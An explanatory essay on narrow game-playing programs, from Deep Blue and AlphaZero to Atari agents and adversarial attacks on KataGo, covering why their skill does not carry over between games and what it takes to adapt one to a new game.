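# Narrow game-playing programs: why they cannot switch games, what it takes to adapt them, and whether they have goals

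## What does it mean to call a game-playing program an idiot savant?

The best game-playing programs now play far better than any person. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Neither program could have made a legal move in the other's game. Both are narrow programs, which means they perform well on one task, or a small fixed set of tasks, and cannot act on others. For about thirty years, people have called such programs "idiot savants", a term from nineteenth-century medicine.

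The phrase "idiot savant" combines a compliment with an insult, and the insult is vague. It could mean that the program plays without thinking, or that it can do nothing except play. Its target is also unclear, since "the program" may mean the finished player, the procedure that produced it, or the whole project, including its engineers.

### From medicine to chess

The physician John Langdon Down introduced the term "idiot savant" in 1887, from the French for "learned idiot". He had known some ten young people who had unusual powers, such as reciting a book after one reading or always knowing the time to the minute, but whose reasoning was, in his view, severely defective. "Idiot" was then a technical term for someone with a profound intellectual disability. Many of the people whom doctors called idiot savants did not fit that definition, and doctors eventually adopted the term "savant syndrome".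 Treffert's *The savant syndrome* (2009), a medical review, describes an "island of genius" that contrasts with a person's overall disability, and reports that up to one in ten autistic people have such abilities, in varying degrees.

The term "idiot savant" is now offensive, and not only because of the word "idiot". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that people have often stereotyped autistic people as idiot savants, although many autistic people have no savant skill and some savants are not autistic. The term "narrow program" avoids the slur while still conveying that the program's skill is confined to a narrow area.

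By the end of 1997, the phrase had been applied to a chess program. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher van Gelder (1997) described the face-saving response to Kasparov's defeat, which was that Deep Blue was a "mechanistic idiot savant" and that losing to it was no more shameful than a pole-vaulter losing to a helicopter. He called people who held this view deflationists and contrasted them with alarmists, who saw the machine as the first of an army of superhuman intellects. He noted that IBM was itself a leading deflationist because it did not want to be cast as Dr Frankenstein.

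The deflationists made two separate arguments. The first was that Deep Blue chose its moves mindlessly, by searching through billions of possibilities where Kasparov considered at most a few hundred. The second was that Deep Blue, which could not even play draughts, failed a test from Descartes. He proposed that one could tell a person from an automaton by trying out a range of skills, because a machine does only what its makers designed it to do.

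Van Gelder agreed that Deep Blue's range was narrow but denied that it was mindless. Chess has too many continuations for blind enumeration to work, so Deep Blue also relied on a large stock of chess knowledge, which a team that included a grandmaster had spent years refining. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist McDermott (1997) reached a similar verdict by a different argument, concluding that the machine was "a little bit" intelligent. He thought narrowness was a good reason to withhold the word "intelligent" from a machine that could win a chess game but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. But he called the complaint about blind calculation a fallacy, because any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and a single neuron's activity looks as blind as anything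 in Deep Blue.

McDermott's reply seems right, because if blind low-level steps ruled out intelligence, they would rule it out in brains too. But it doesn't address the other half of the insult, which is that these programs are narrow.

After AlphaGo, researchers made the same point in milder words. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told a conference that machine-learning systems were "AI savants", according to MIT Technology Review. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* that the lowest kindergartner in the school chess club is smarter than AlphaGo, a line the reviewer Kassan singled out with approval in *Ten Years Away*. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis did use the full phrase, "a kind of idiot savant", in a passage quoted by JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine,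 but they were describing deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, rather than any particular game program.

### Where the comparison fails

A savant's skill is one part of the person's life. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* gives the artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws hyper-detailed cityscapes from memory, as a well-known example. He also has to get to the building he draws, eat, and decide whether to draw that day. The medical definition compares a savant's talent with that person's own general level of functioning, which may be low but is never absent. The talent also doesn't seem to come at the expense of everything else. Earlier research summarised in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant children with autism* found that autistic people with special abilities tend to show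 better social skills than those without.

Deep Blue has no general ability for its chess to stand out from. Without its chess program, it is just a computer with nothing running. The comparison therefore wrongly suggests a stunted mind behind the talent, one that might be coaxed into doing more or might resent being kept at the board. Whether a program that plays to win can be said to want anything is a separate question, and calling it a savant assumes an answer.

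Etzioni made the point more usefully by imagining an interview with AlphaGo. He would ask whether it could play again, play poker, cross the street, or tell us about the game. The answer is no each time, but for different reasons.

AlphaGo can play again if an engineer restarts it, but it does not ask for a rematch or set one up. According to MIT Technology Review, Etzioni distinguished between intelligence and autonomy, and a system may have a great deal of intelligence for one specific task but very little autonomy. Playing poker would take a wider range within games, and of the four abilities it is the nearest to what AlphaGo already does. Crossing the street takes eyes, a body and some grasp of traffic. O'Reilly's *What AI needs is a dose of realism* records that Etzioni liked to say his six-year-old was a lot smarter than AlphaGo because "he can cross the street, more or less". Talking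 about the game takes language, and McDermott had made the same complaint about Deep Blue nineteen years before AlphaGo's match.

A machine could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a chess computer with a robot arm and a timer could set up the board and play again every morning, but this would bring it no closer to playing poker.

### What a game program is made of

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show every part.

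A program first needs a *rules engine*, which is code that lists the legal moves, applies a move, and determines when a game is over and who won. It contains no advice on how to play well. For noughts and crosses, it lists the empty squares, puts a mark in one, and checks the eight lines (three rows, three columns, two diagonals) for three matching marks.

If a neural network is to do the playing, the program also needs an *encoding*, a fixed scheme that turns a position into numbers and turns the network's output numbers back into moves. One could number the squares 1 to 9 from the top left and write 1 for the program's own mark, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square. With the program's cross in the centre and a nought in the top left corner, the position becomes

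(−1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Nine numbers come out at the other end, one for each square, and the program plays on the empty square with the highest number.

An *evaluation function* scores how good a position is. A simple handwritten one for crosses counts the lines that contain no nought, since crosses could still complete those, and subtracts the lines that contain no cross:

score = (lines still open to crosses) − (lines still open to noughts).

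In the position above, the corner nought blocks three of the eight lines and the central cross blocks four, so the score is 5 − 4 = 1. If noughts had replied on the middle of a side instead, that nought would have blocked only two lines, and the score would be 6 − 4 = 2. The function therefore rates the corner as the better reply for noughts. This is correct, because against perfect play the corner draws and the side square loses.

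*Search* means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. The standard rule, called minimax, assumes that the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the program:

value of a position = the highest value among the next positions, if it is the program's turn; the lowest, if it is the opponent's.

Suppose the program plays crosses and looks two moves ahead before opening the game. If it takes the centre, noughts' best reply leaves a score of 1. If it takes a corner, noughts replies in the centre and the score is 4 − 5 = −1. If it takes a side square, the same reply gives 4 − 6 = −2. The program therefore opens in the centre, a preference that comes from counting lines and looking ahead rather than from an explicit instruction.

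Noughts and crosses hardly needs the evaluation function, because there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and a computer can follow them all to the end. A typical chess position has about 35 available moves, according to Van Gelder, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means following about 35¹⁰, or 2.8 million billion, sequences. At Deep Blue's speed of almost a quarter of a billion moves a second, that would take over four months for one turn. A chess program therefore has to discard most lines without following them, and to stop early on the rest and score the positions it has reached. Expert knowledge is used for both tasks. The abstract of the paper that introduced AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, describes the strongest chess programs as relying on "handcrafted evaluation functions" that human experts had refined over several decades;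 Fabius Maximus' *Machines take another big step to superintelligence* (2017) reproduces it.

A program can also learn its evaluation function. The designers set a *reward*, a number that training pushes the system to increase, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The network begins with arbitrary numerical weights and plays badly. In *self-play*, it plays both sides of many games. After each game, the learning procedure adjusts the weights so that positions on the way to a win score a little higher and positions on the way to a loss score a little lower. Quanta Magazine (2018) describes this process for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started with only the rules of Go, playing random moves and studying no human games. It later won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

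When training stops, the network's weights stay fixed. This trained network and the search together make up the program that plays the game.

### Which part is narrow?

Suppose an engineer has trained a network to play noughts and crosses in this way, and a visitor asks whether it can also play on a four-by-four board.

The trained network cannot play on the new board, because it takes nine numbers as input and the new board has sixteen squares. But the learning method, the cycle of self-play and adjustment, doesn't depend on the number of squares, so the engineer can run it again once she has rewritten the rules engine and the encoding. That produces a second network with its own weights. It is therefore more accurate to say that the engineer used the same method to make another program than to say that the first program learned a new game.

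The question "can it play another game?" combines three questions: whether this trained network can play it, whether people can run the learning method again on it, and how much human work it takes to get from the old player to the new one. For the larger board, the trained network can't play, but people can run the learning method again, with perhaps an afternoon of work. The trained network can't play poker either, and the other two questions need much more thought there.

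Public discussion often confuses a training method with the programs it produces, partly because both go by the same name. AlphaZero, as a method, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play shogi. Scientific American contrasted AlphaZero with earlier programs that people had to prepare for a specific task, and described it as learning to play games "on its own", through around 60 million games against itself. That is a fair description of how it learned to play, but people still had to set it up, which included creating an encoding for each game.

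Etzioni made his best-known claim to another audience: "Machine learning today is 99 percent human work" (KMWorld, *Picked up from the podium*). He added that superhuman performance on a narrow task is not human performance. According to MIT Technology Review, his reasoning is that people must label the data (this is a dog, this is a cat) and then supply suitable algorithms. He had similarly argued in *Wired* in 2016, shortly after the Lee Sedol match, that deep learning is "far from magic" (UW CSE, *Oren Etzioni in Wired*, 2016).

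Etzioni's list fits the first AlphaGo fairly well, since the program learned from millions of positions in tens of thousands of human games. It fits AlphaGo Zero less well, because self-play removes the labelling. The rules engine determines who won, and the reward follows from that. The other item on the list still applies, because people chose the game, wrote its rules as code, designed the encoding and the network, set the reward and decided when to stop. Google made a similar point after the 2016 match, when it wrote that AlphaGo "is really a human achievement".

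The 99 per cent is a figure of speech. Neither report of it gives a way to measure it, and a good one is hard to think of because engineers' time and processors' time have no common unit. But the underlying claim is sound. The flexibility that people credit to a game-playing system often comes from the engineers who adapt it.

### Is there a scale from narrow to general?

The usual view divides AI into three levels, with narrow programs at the lowest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel assemble their version of this view from its best-known proponents. The futurist Ray Kurzweil defined narrow AI in 2005 as systems that perform, at human level or better, a specific function that once required human intelligence. He expected these systems to become gradually less narrow as engineers refined and combined their methods. The next level is artificial general intelligence, which most writers take to mean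 roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. The highest is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had given the reason for expecting this last step. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines.

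Deep Blue is hard to place on this ladder. It ranks below us because it can only play chess, even though it plays chess better than we do.

As Chilson and Schwitzgebel present her view, the philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant AI" for systems that are superhuman in restricted applications and far below human ability elsewhere. She classes savant AI as a form of "hyperintelligence", alongside superintelligence rather than below it. Her main examples are chatbots built on language models. She contrasts them with the "calculator-like" intelligence of systems that excel at chess and Go, because chatbots handle many kinds of task but still stumble over things most adults find easy, such as counting. Her category therefore describes a rather different machine from the chess computer that people called an idiot savant in 1997, which had only one ability. A chatbot, with its many abilities and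 the strange gaps between them, is arguably closer to a human savant.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say that it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Placing two systems on one scale would require sorting a vast number of possible goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts. They argue that no single way of doing this is best. One scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give it a very different score. Humans have gaps in their abilities too. We are hopeless in the deep sea, cannot sense electric fields in water, and cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. On this view, every intelligence is narrow in some respects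 and general to some degree, and machine intelligence is likely to be "strange", brilliant and inept in combinations we are not used to seeing in people.

A defender of the ladder can reasonably reply that if abilities tend to rise and fall together, a single number can summarise them usefully even when the weights are somewhat arbitrary. In people, scores on different mental tests do tend to correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that IQ tests may track something broader in humans, but they deny that the correlation carries over to other kinds of system. They rely on Howard Gardner's theory of separate intelligences, which many psychologists dispute. They don't need the theory for game programs, at least, because Deep Blue's strength at chess is no evidence of strength at draughts, which it cannot play. Van Gelder reached a similar conclusion in 1997. He explained Deep Blue's limits by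 saying that there are many kinds of intelligence, and that skill in a closed formal system like chess is a different kind from the common sense needed to do the weekly shopping.

Some comparisons of narrowness are sound even without a single scale. A system that can play chess as well as Deep Blue, and draughts too, has a wider range than Deep Blue however one weights the two games. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument does rule out treating "narrow" as a natural kind with a sharp boundary. Narrowness is a matter of degree, and for a game-playing program one can measure it fairly concretely by which other games it can play, how well it can play them, how much work it takes to get it to do so, and who does that work.

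## Why does skill at one game not carry over to another?

Deep Blue's makers put its chess knowledge in by hand, much of it in the hardware. The machine that beat Kasparov had 480 custom chess chips, which Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, credits with most of its computing power. According to design slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processors, 30 nodes of an IBM supercomputer held 16 chips each, and every chip had its own circuits for generating chess moves, detecting repeated positions, scoring positions and controlling the search. The designers cared more about how much they could fit on the chip than about its speed. They aimed to include every evaluation term in the chess books, add terms for the known weaknesses of computer players, and leave connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses turned up.

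*Deep Blue* (2002), the team's fuller account by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, describes an evaluation function that could recognise about 8,000 patterns. Some were used to score a rook by how open the column in front of it was, and others to score the safety of the king. The team chose most of these patterns, and set most of their values, by hand.

None of this helps with draughts, which has no rooks or checkmate, but the general plan does carry over. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes how programs for chess, draughts and Othello all paired a search function with an evaluation function, as Alan Turing proposed in 1952. An engineer could follow the same plan for draughts but would have to write a new evaluation function. Reusing Deep Blue's design would also require a new chip, because the old one generates only chess moves.

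A program that learns its evaluation function might seem less tied to its game. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* contrasts Deep Blue, whose programmers could add instructions of the form "if this position occurs, do that", with AlphaGo, whose knowledge lay in the weights of its networks, where nobody could write in a rule. AlphaZero is a better test of this than AlphaGo because DeepMind used one learning method, with nearly the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go.

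### What goes into the chess network and what comes out

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero and set out its encoding in full. The network receives a position as a stack of grids, called planes, each the size of the board. One plane marks the squares where the player's own knights stand, another marks the opponent's knights, and so on for the six kinds of piece on each side. Two more planes record whether the position has occurred before. That makes 14 planes, and the network receives such a set for each of the last eight positions. Seven further planes cover the player's colour, the move count, both sides' castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The total for chess is

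8 × 14 + 7 = 119.

Go has only one kind of piece, so it needs two planes for each of the eight positions and one for colour, or 8 × 2 + 1 = 17 planes. Shogi has more kinds of piece than chess and lets players return captured pieces to the board, so it also needs planes for the number of captured pieces each player holds. Its total is 8 × 45 + 2 = 362 planes.

The outputs differ too. The chess network assigns a probability to every combination of a starting square and one of 73 ways of leaving it. Of the 73, 56 are straight-line moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight are knight's moves, and nine promote a pawn to something other than a queen. The Go network assigns a probability to placing a stone on each of the board's 361 points and to passing.

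| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 19 × 19 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
| Input planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Numbers in | 6,137 | 7,616 | 29,322 |
| Possible moves out | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |

The chess network takes 119 planes of 8 × 8 as input, but a Go position is encoded as 17 planes of 19 × 19. The difference in board size is the smaller problem, because most of the network consists of convolutions, which are 3 × 3 filters that can slide across a large board as easily as a small one. But each filter in the first layer has separate weights for each of the 119 planes, so the program stops with an error if it is given only 17.

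An engineer can force a Go position into AlphaZero's chess network by cutting an eight-by-eight corner out of the Go board, putting the black stones in the plane for the player's pawns and the white stones in the plane for the opponent's pawns, and filling the other planes with zeros. The network then outputs 4,672 probabilities. Each is for a move like "pick up the piece on c3 and move it two squares north-east", but the only kind of move in Go, apart from passing, is to put a new stone on the board. AlphaZero then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. All 4,672 moves are illegal in Go, so there are no probabilities left to rescale.

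For any input, the network also outputs a single number, its estimate of the game's result. Here the network would estimate the result of a chess game with many pawns and no kings.

She could also relabel the outputs so that any chess move ending on c3 counts as placing a stone on c3. This would produce legal Go moves, but the network's training would not have made them good.

The choice of encoding is partly arbitrary. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, and got almost the same result with slightly slower training. But a network's weights adapt to the encoding it is trained with, so even two chess networks can be incompatible. Engineers still had to choose encodings for DeepMind's later program MuZero, which looks ahead using a learned model of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes encoding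 a move as eight planes in chess and eleven in shogi, each the size of that game's board.

### What the chess network has learned

Mismatched inputs and outputs are an interface problem that could conceivably be fixed. It is harder to say whether anything the program does between input and output would be useful in another game.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside a trained network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, "has the bishop pair" is 1 if the player has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 if not. They took many concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a leading chess program with handwritten knowledge, and wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and features of the pawn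 structure.

To find out whether the network had picked up a concept, they used a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal numbers:

predicted value of the concept = w · z + b.

Here z is the list of 16,384 numbers that one layer of the network produces for a position, and the researchers chose w and b to fit up to 100,000 positions from human games. They penalised large values in w, so that the formula could draw on only a small part of the layer. They then tried the formula on new positions and scored it with

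r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The formula is too simple to compute much about chess by itself, so a high score suggests that the network has already computed the quantity being predicted.

The probes predicted many concepts well. After 64,000 training steps, a probe halfway through the network's 20 layers could predict Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its separate judgements, with an r² above 0.75. Before 16,000 steps, it could barely predict the score. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which implies that the network looks at least one move ahead before the search begins. McGrath and colleagues separately tried to predict the network's estimate of the game's result from human concepts. Early in training,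 the number of pieces on each side mattered most, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

These are facts about chess. The network learned them because they help predict who wins at chess, and a second training run from scratch learned much the same concepts in a similar order. Knowledge about king safety is no use in Go, which has no king. The network's knowledge is also specific to the search it works with. When McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong, they found 12 in which it favoured White too much, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because Stockfish's search always plays such exchanges out. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network has to take the threatened queen into account.

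McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes have limits. Probes show a correlation, so the network might be tracking something that tends to accompany the concept rather than the concept itself. They barely detected some concepts, many of them to do with pawns. They also don't test transfer between games. A chess network has presumably learned something about moving along diagonals that could be useful in shogi, which also has bishops. Silver and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it would be, because each game's network started from random weights.

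### Small changes within one game

A gentler test changes one detail while keeping the same game and encoding. If a network has learned the game roughly as a person would, a small change should not make it play much worse.

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Schema Networks* with Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They trained A3C, a standard deep-learning method of the time, on the ordinary game, then tested it without further training on altered versions. In these versions, they raised the paddle by a few pixels, put an obstacle in the middle of the screen, replaced the wall with a small group of moving bricks, or removed the bricks and added two extra balls to keep in the air.

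A3C averaged 0.6 points with the raised paddle and 9.6 with the obstacle. A second version, which also received labels for the paddle, ball and bricks, averaged 11.1 and 8.0. Kansky and colleagues' Schema Network scored 41.4 and 35.2. It learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and uses them to plan its moves. Those rules still hold when the paddle moves up a few pixels, so the Schema Network had nothing new to learn.

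This result is weaker evidence against deep learning than it looks. Kansky and colleagues built the winning system and chose the tests. They trained A3C on only 200,000 frames and did not report its score on ordinary Breakout, so its drop in score on the tests is unknown, and it may have played ordinary Breakout poorly too.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem, because they trained both systems until neither was still improving. In training, bricks of six colours earned a point, bricks of two colours lost one, and the bad bricks were in random places. For the test, they put all the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference for either side and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 with the extra labels. The scores varied a lot from game to game, but A3C's lack of preference suggests that it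 had not learned which colours were worth hitting.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, ran a fairer test. They used the alternative modes that Atari's designers had built into the games for human players decades earlier, so no researcher had picked the changes to make a program look bad. They tested DQN, the method DeepMind had used to learn dozens of Atari games, with a separate network for each. They also trained for much longer, giving a network 50 million frames on a game's default mode. They then tested it on other modes and compared its results on each with those of a network trained on that mode for just as long.

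| Altered mode | Trained on the default mode | Trained on this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: the same, with a harsher penalty for collisions | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Freeway: traffic that changes speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero: start at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero: start at level 10 | 33.9 | 326.1 |
| Breakout: hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 |
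| Space Invaders: moving shields, wider ship | 140.4 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders: hidden aliens | 179.0 | 518.0 |

In eight of the nine modes, the network from the default mode did worse, and in the ninth neither network scored. Some of the gaps are easy to explain. In Hero, the later levels are harder, and results varied widely between runs. The gap in Freeway is harder to explain, because the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and "go up and avoid the cars" works in every mode. Farebrother and colleagues remark that DQN does not seem to have learned this strategy.

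They also reduced this narrowness by training networks with a penalty on large weights, or with random units switched off at each step so that the network could not rely on just a few of them. These networks learned a new mode considerably faster when trained further on it. So part of the narrowness came from the training method, but even these networks needed more training before they did well on the new mode.

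Researchers have since built larger collections of altered games. *HackAtari* (2024) offers 50 variations on 16 Atari games, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used some of them to compare programs with people. This time the changes made the games easier. People did much better on 11 of the 15 simplified games than on the originals and clearly better on two more, but slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. The deep-learning programs, which included DQN and several newer methods, did far worse on most of the simplified games.

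A program that gets worse when its game gets easier has learned something different from what a person learns. But the researchers chose those 15 variations because they expected people to do well on them and most programs did badly. The experiment therefore confirms that such cases exist and that people handle them, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

### An opponent unlike any in training

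The opponent can change while the rules, the board and the encoding stay the same. KataGo, a free Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and had their program play it repeatedly, rewarding only wins.

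A program trained to attack KataGo won more than 97 per cent of its games against it at superhuman strength, although the program plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Its main method is to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. An earlier version of the attack made KataGo pass too soon under a scoring rule common in computer Go, and Go players objected that it exploited a technicality. The ring attack is harder to dismiss because it captures stones under any rules. It also worked against other strong Go programs, and one of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned to use it without a computer's help.

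This attack has proved hard to defend against. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defenses: adding hand-made examples of the attack to KataGo's training, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing its convolutions with a different kind of network. Some stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against the defended programs beat all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

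People fall for tricks too, but a strong player who lost a big group this way would look out for rings in the next game. KataGo's weights do not change between games, so the same trick works on it again, and only its developers can do anything about it.

### Breadth follows training

KataGo is also the best evidence that a trained network can play more than one version of its game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), by KataGo's creator, David Wu, describes how he trained one network on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19 under several sets of rules. The network could handle different board sizes because convolutions work on a board of any size. Wu added an input plane marking which points are on the board and inputs for the rules in force, and the same weights then played well on all of these boards.

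The noughts-and-crosses network from the previous section could not play on a four-by-four board because of how it was designed and trained, as KataGo shows. If the engineer had used convolutions and trained on both boards, a single network could have learned to play on both.

But KataGo learned to handle variation only where Wu had varied its training. The boards and rules changed from game to game, but the opponent was always KataGo itself, and nothing in self-play favours the odd, losing-looking moves that set up the ring. Similarly, each Atari network had trained on a single mode, and nothing in that training penalised it for relying on details that never changed. If the paddle is always at the same height, a network can score well without learning that the height doesn't matter.

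Farebrother and colleagues' remedy gives this explanation some support, since making it harder for the network to rely on a few details did make its features more reusable. The explanation also implies a problem for anyone who wants a general player, because variety in training helps only with the kinds of change that someone thought to include, and nobody had thought of the ring attack.

### Do people carry skill over?

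There is surprisingly little evidence that being good at one game makes a person better at others, though the unfavorable comparison between these programs and people assumes it does.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Gobet and Simon later pooled such experiments in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* (1996) and found that stronger players keep a small advantage on random boards. Even so, most of a master's memory for chess seems to be memory for the kinds of position that occur in real games. McGrath and colleagues found something similar in AlphaZero.

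Psychologists distinguish *near transfer*, to a task much like the one a person practised, from *far transfer*, to a task that has little in common with it. Many schools teach chess in the hope of far transfer, especially to mathematics. Sala and Gobet combined the results of 24 studies in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016). Pupils who had chess lessons did modestly better on average, by about a third of a standard deviation. But hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new and enjoyable activity, so the gain may have come from novelty or extra attention. Their 2017 review of chess, music and memory training, *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found that better-designed studies showed smaller benefits, and concluded that far transfer rarely occurs, if at all.

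These results concern school mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a chess master would be good at Go. Transfer between similar games is more plausible, and people do something like it easily in the simplified Atari games. But if chess trained a general ability to think ahead, the better studies should have found some sign of it.

A chess master and a chess beginner who take up Go on the same day can each read the rules in ten minutes and make legal moves in their first game. The master has better habits of looking ahead and is used to long games, which may give her a head start. But her openings and her sense of when a king is in danger are useless in Go, and any decent club player will beat her. Both can start at once because they understand written instructions, see stones as objects that stay where they are put, and already know what it means to surround something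 or to take turns.

The main advantage humans have over a narrow program therefore seems to be that they learn new games quickly. This is also transfer in a sense, but mostly from ordinary life and very little from chess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* suggests that building more human-like assumptions into programs could narrow the gap. The Schema Network, an early attempt at this, was built to assume that the world consists of objects that affect one another.

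People need far fewer games to learn Go than AlphaZero did. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 21 million games against itself to learn it, while someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because AlphaZero ended up stronger than any person and must have reached the level of a decent amateur much earlier. But a person can reach that level without playing thousands of games, and can start by reading the rules.

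## What must be rebuilt to move a program from one board game to another?

An AlphaZero-style program can't learn a new board game by reading the rules as a person would, so an engineer has to turn them into code and then do several more jobs before the program plays well. These jobs are much the same for any board game, but some take only minutes, while one can require the computing power of a data centre.

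### From noughts and crosses to Connect Four

Suppose an engineer has an open-source program that learned noughts and crosses by AlphaZero's method and wants it to play Connect Four. Connect Four has an upright board with seven columns and six rows. Two players take turns dropping a disc into a column, where it falls to the lowest empty square, and the first to get four in a row wins. A hobbyist could make this change. *How to build your own AlphaZero AI using Python and Keras*, an online tutorial, covers building a Connect Four player of this kind and adapting the code to other games.

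A well-organised program keeps everything specific to the game in one file. The search and training code accesses the board only by calling a short list of functions in that file, nine in one common design.

| Function | Noughts and crosses | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the starting board | Empty, 3 × 3 | Empty, 6 × 7 |
| Give the board's size | 3 by 3 | 6 by 7 |
| Give the number of possible moves | 9, one per square | 7, one per column |
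| List the legal moves | Empty squares | Columns that are not full |
| Apply a move | Mark the chosen square | Put a disc in the column's lowest empty square |
| Determine whether the game is over and who won | Check 8 lines of three | Check 69 lines of four |
| Show the board from the current player's side | Swap 1 and −1 if needed | The same |
| List equivalent positions | 8 | 2 |
| Turn the board into text, to look up positions already searched | Read off the squares in order | The same |

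The engineer has to change seven of the nine parts, and most of them need only a few lines of code. The longest is the check for a win, which has to cover 24 horizontal, 21 vertical and 24 diagonal lines on the board.

The encoding is nearly as easy. The board becomes 42 numbers instead of nine, still using 1, −1 and 0. She could keep one output per square, as in noughts and crosses, but the column determines where the disc lands, so at most seven squares are legal on any turn. She therefore needs only seven outputs, one per column.

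Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions that can arise in play, so a program could store the right move for each. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion, so the network has to evaluate positions that never came up in its training.

### Which mirror images still count

If a noughts-and-crosses board is turned ninety degrees, the best move turns with it. Counting rotations and reflections, every position has eight equivalent versions, and the program can train on all eight after playing only one game. In Connect Four, discs fall, so only the original position and its left-right mirror image are equivalent. Training code that mirrors the board must also reverse the order of the seven move probabilities.

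This step is easy to get wrong without noticing. If she keeps the old list of eight, a quarter turn makes the 6 × 7 board 7 × 6, and the program stops with an error. But turning the board upside down leaves its shape unchanged, so the program can keep training on positions where the discs hang from the top.

A programmer who posts as pavolkacej was adding chess to an open-source program and asked whether one mirror image was enough or whether he should always return eight versions, as other games in the collection did. In December 2021, he reported that he had followed the Othello code. Othello has all eight symmetries, but chess has none that hold strictly, because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs on the two sides of the board. If he copied all eight, he was training his network on boards where pawns move sideways.

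### Search settings and retraining

The minimax search described earlier considers every reply and assumes the worst. AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which follows one line of play at a time, hundreds of times per turn, and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. At each position along the way, it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result the search has found after that move, P is the probability the network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of times the search has tried any move from that position. The engineer sets the constant c, and a high value makes the search try neglected moves more often.

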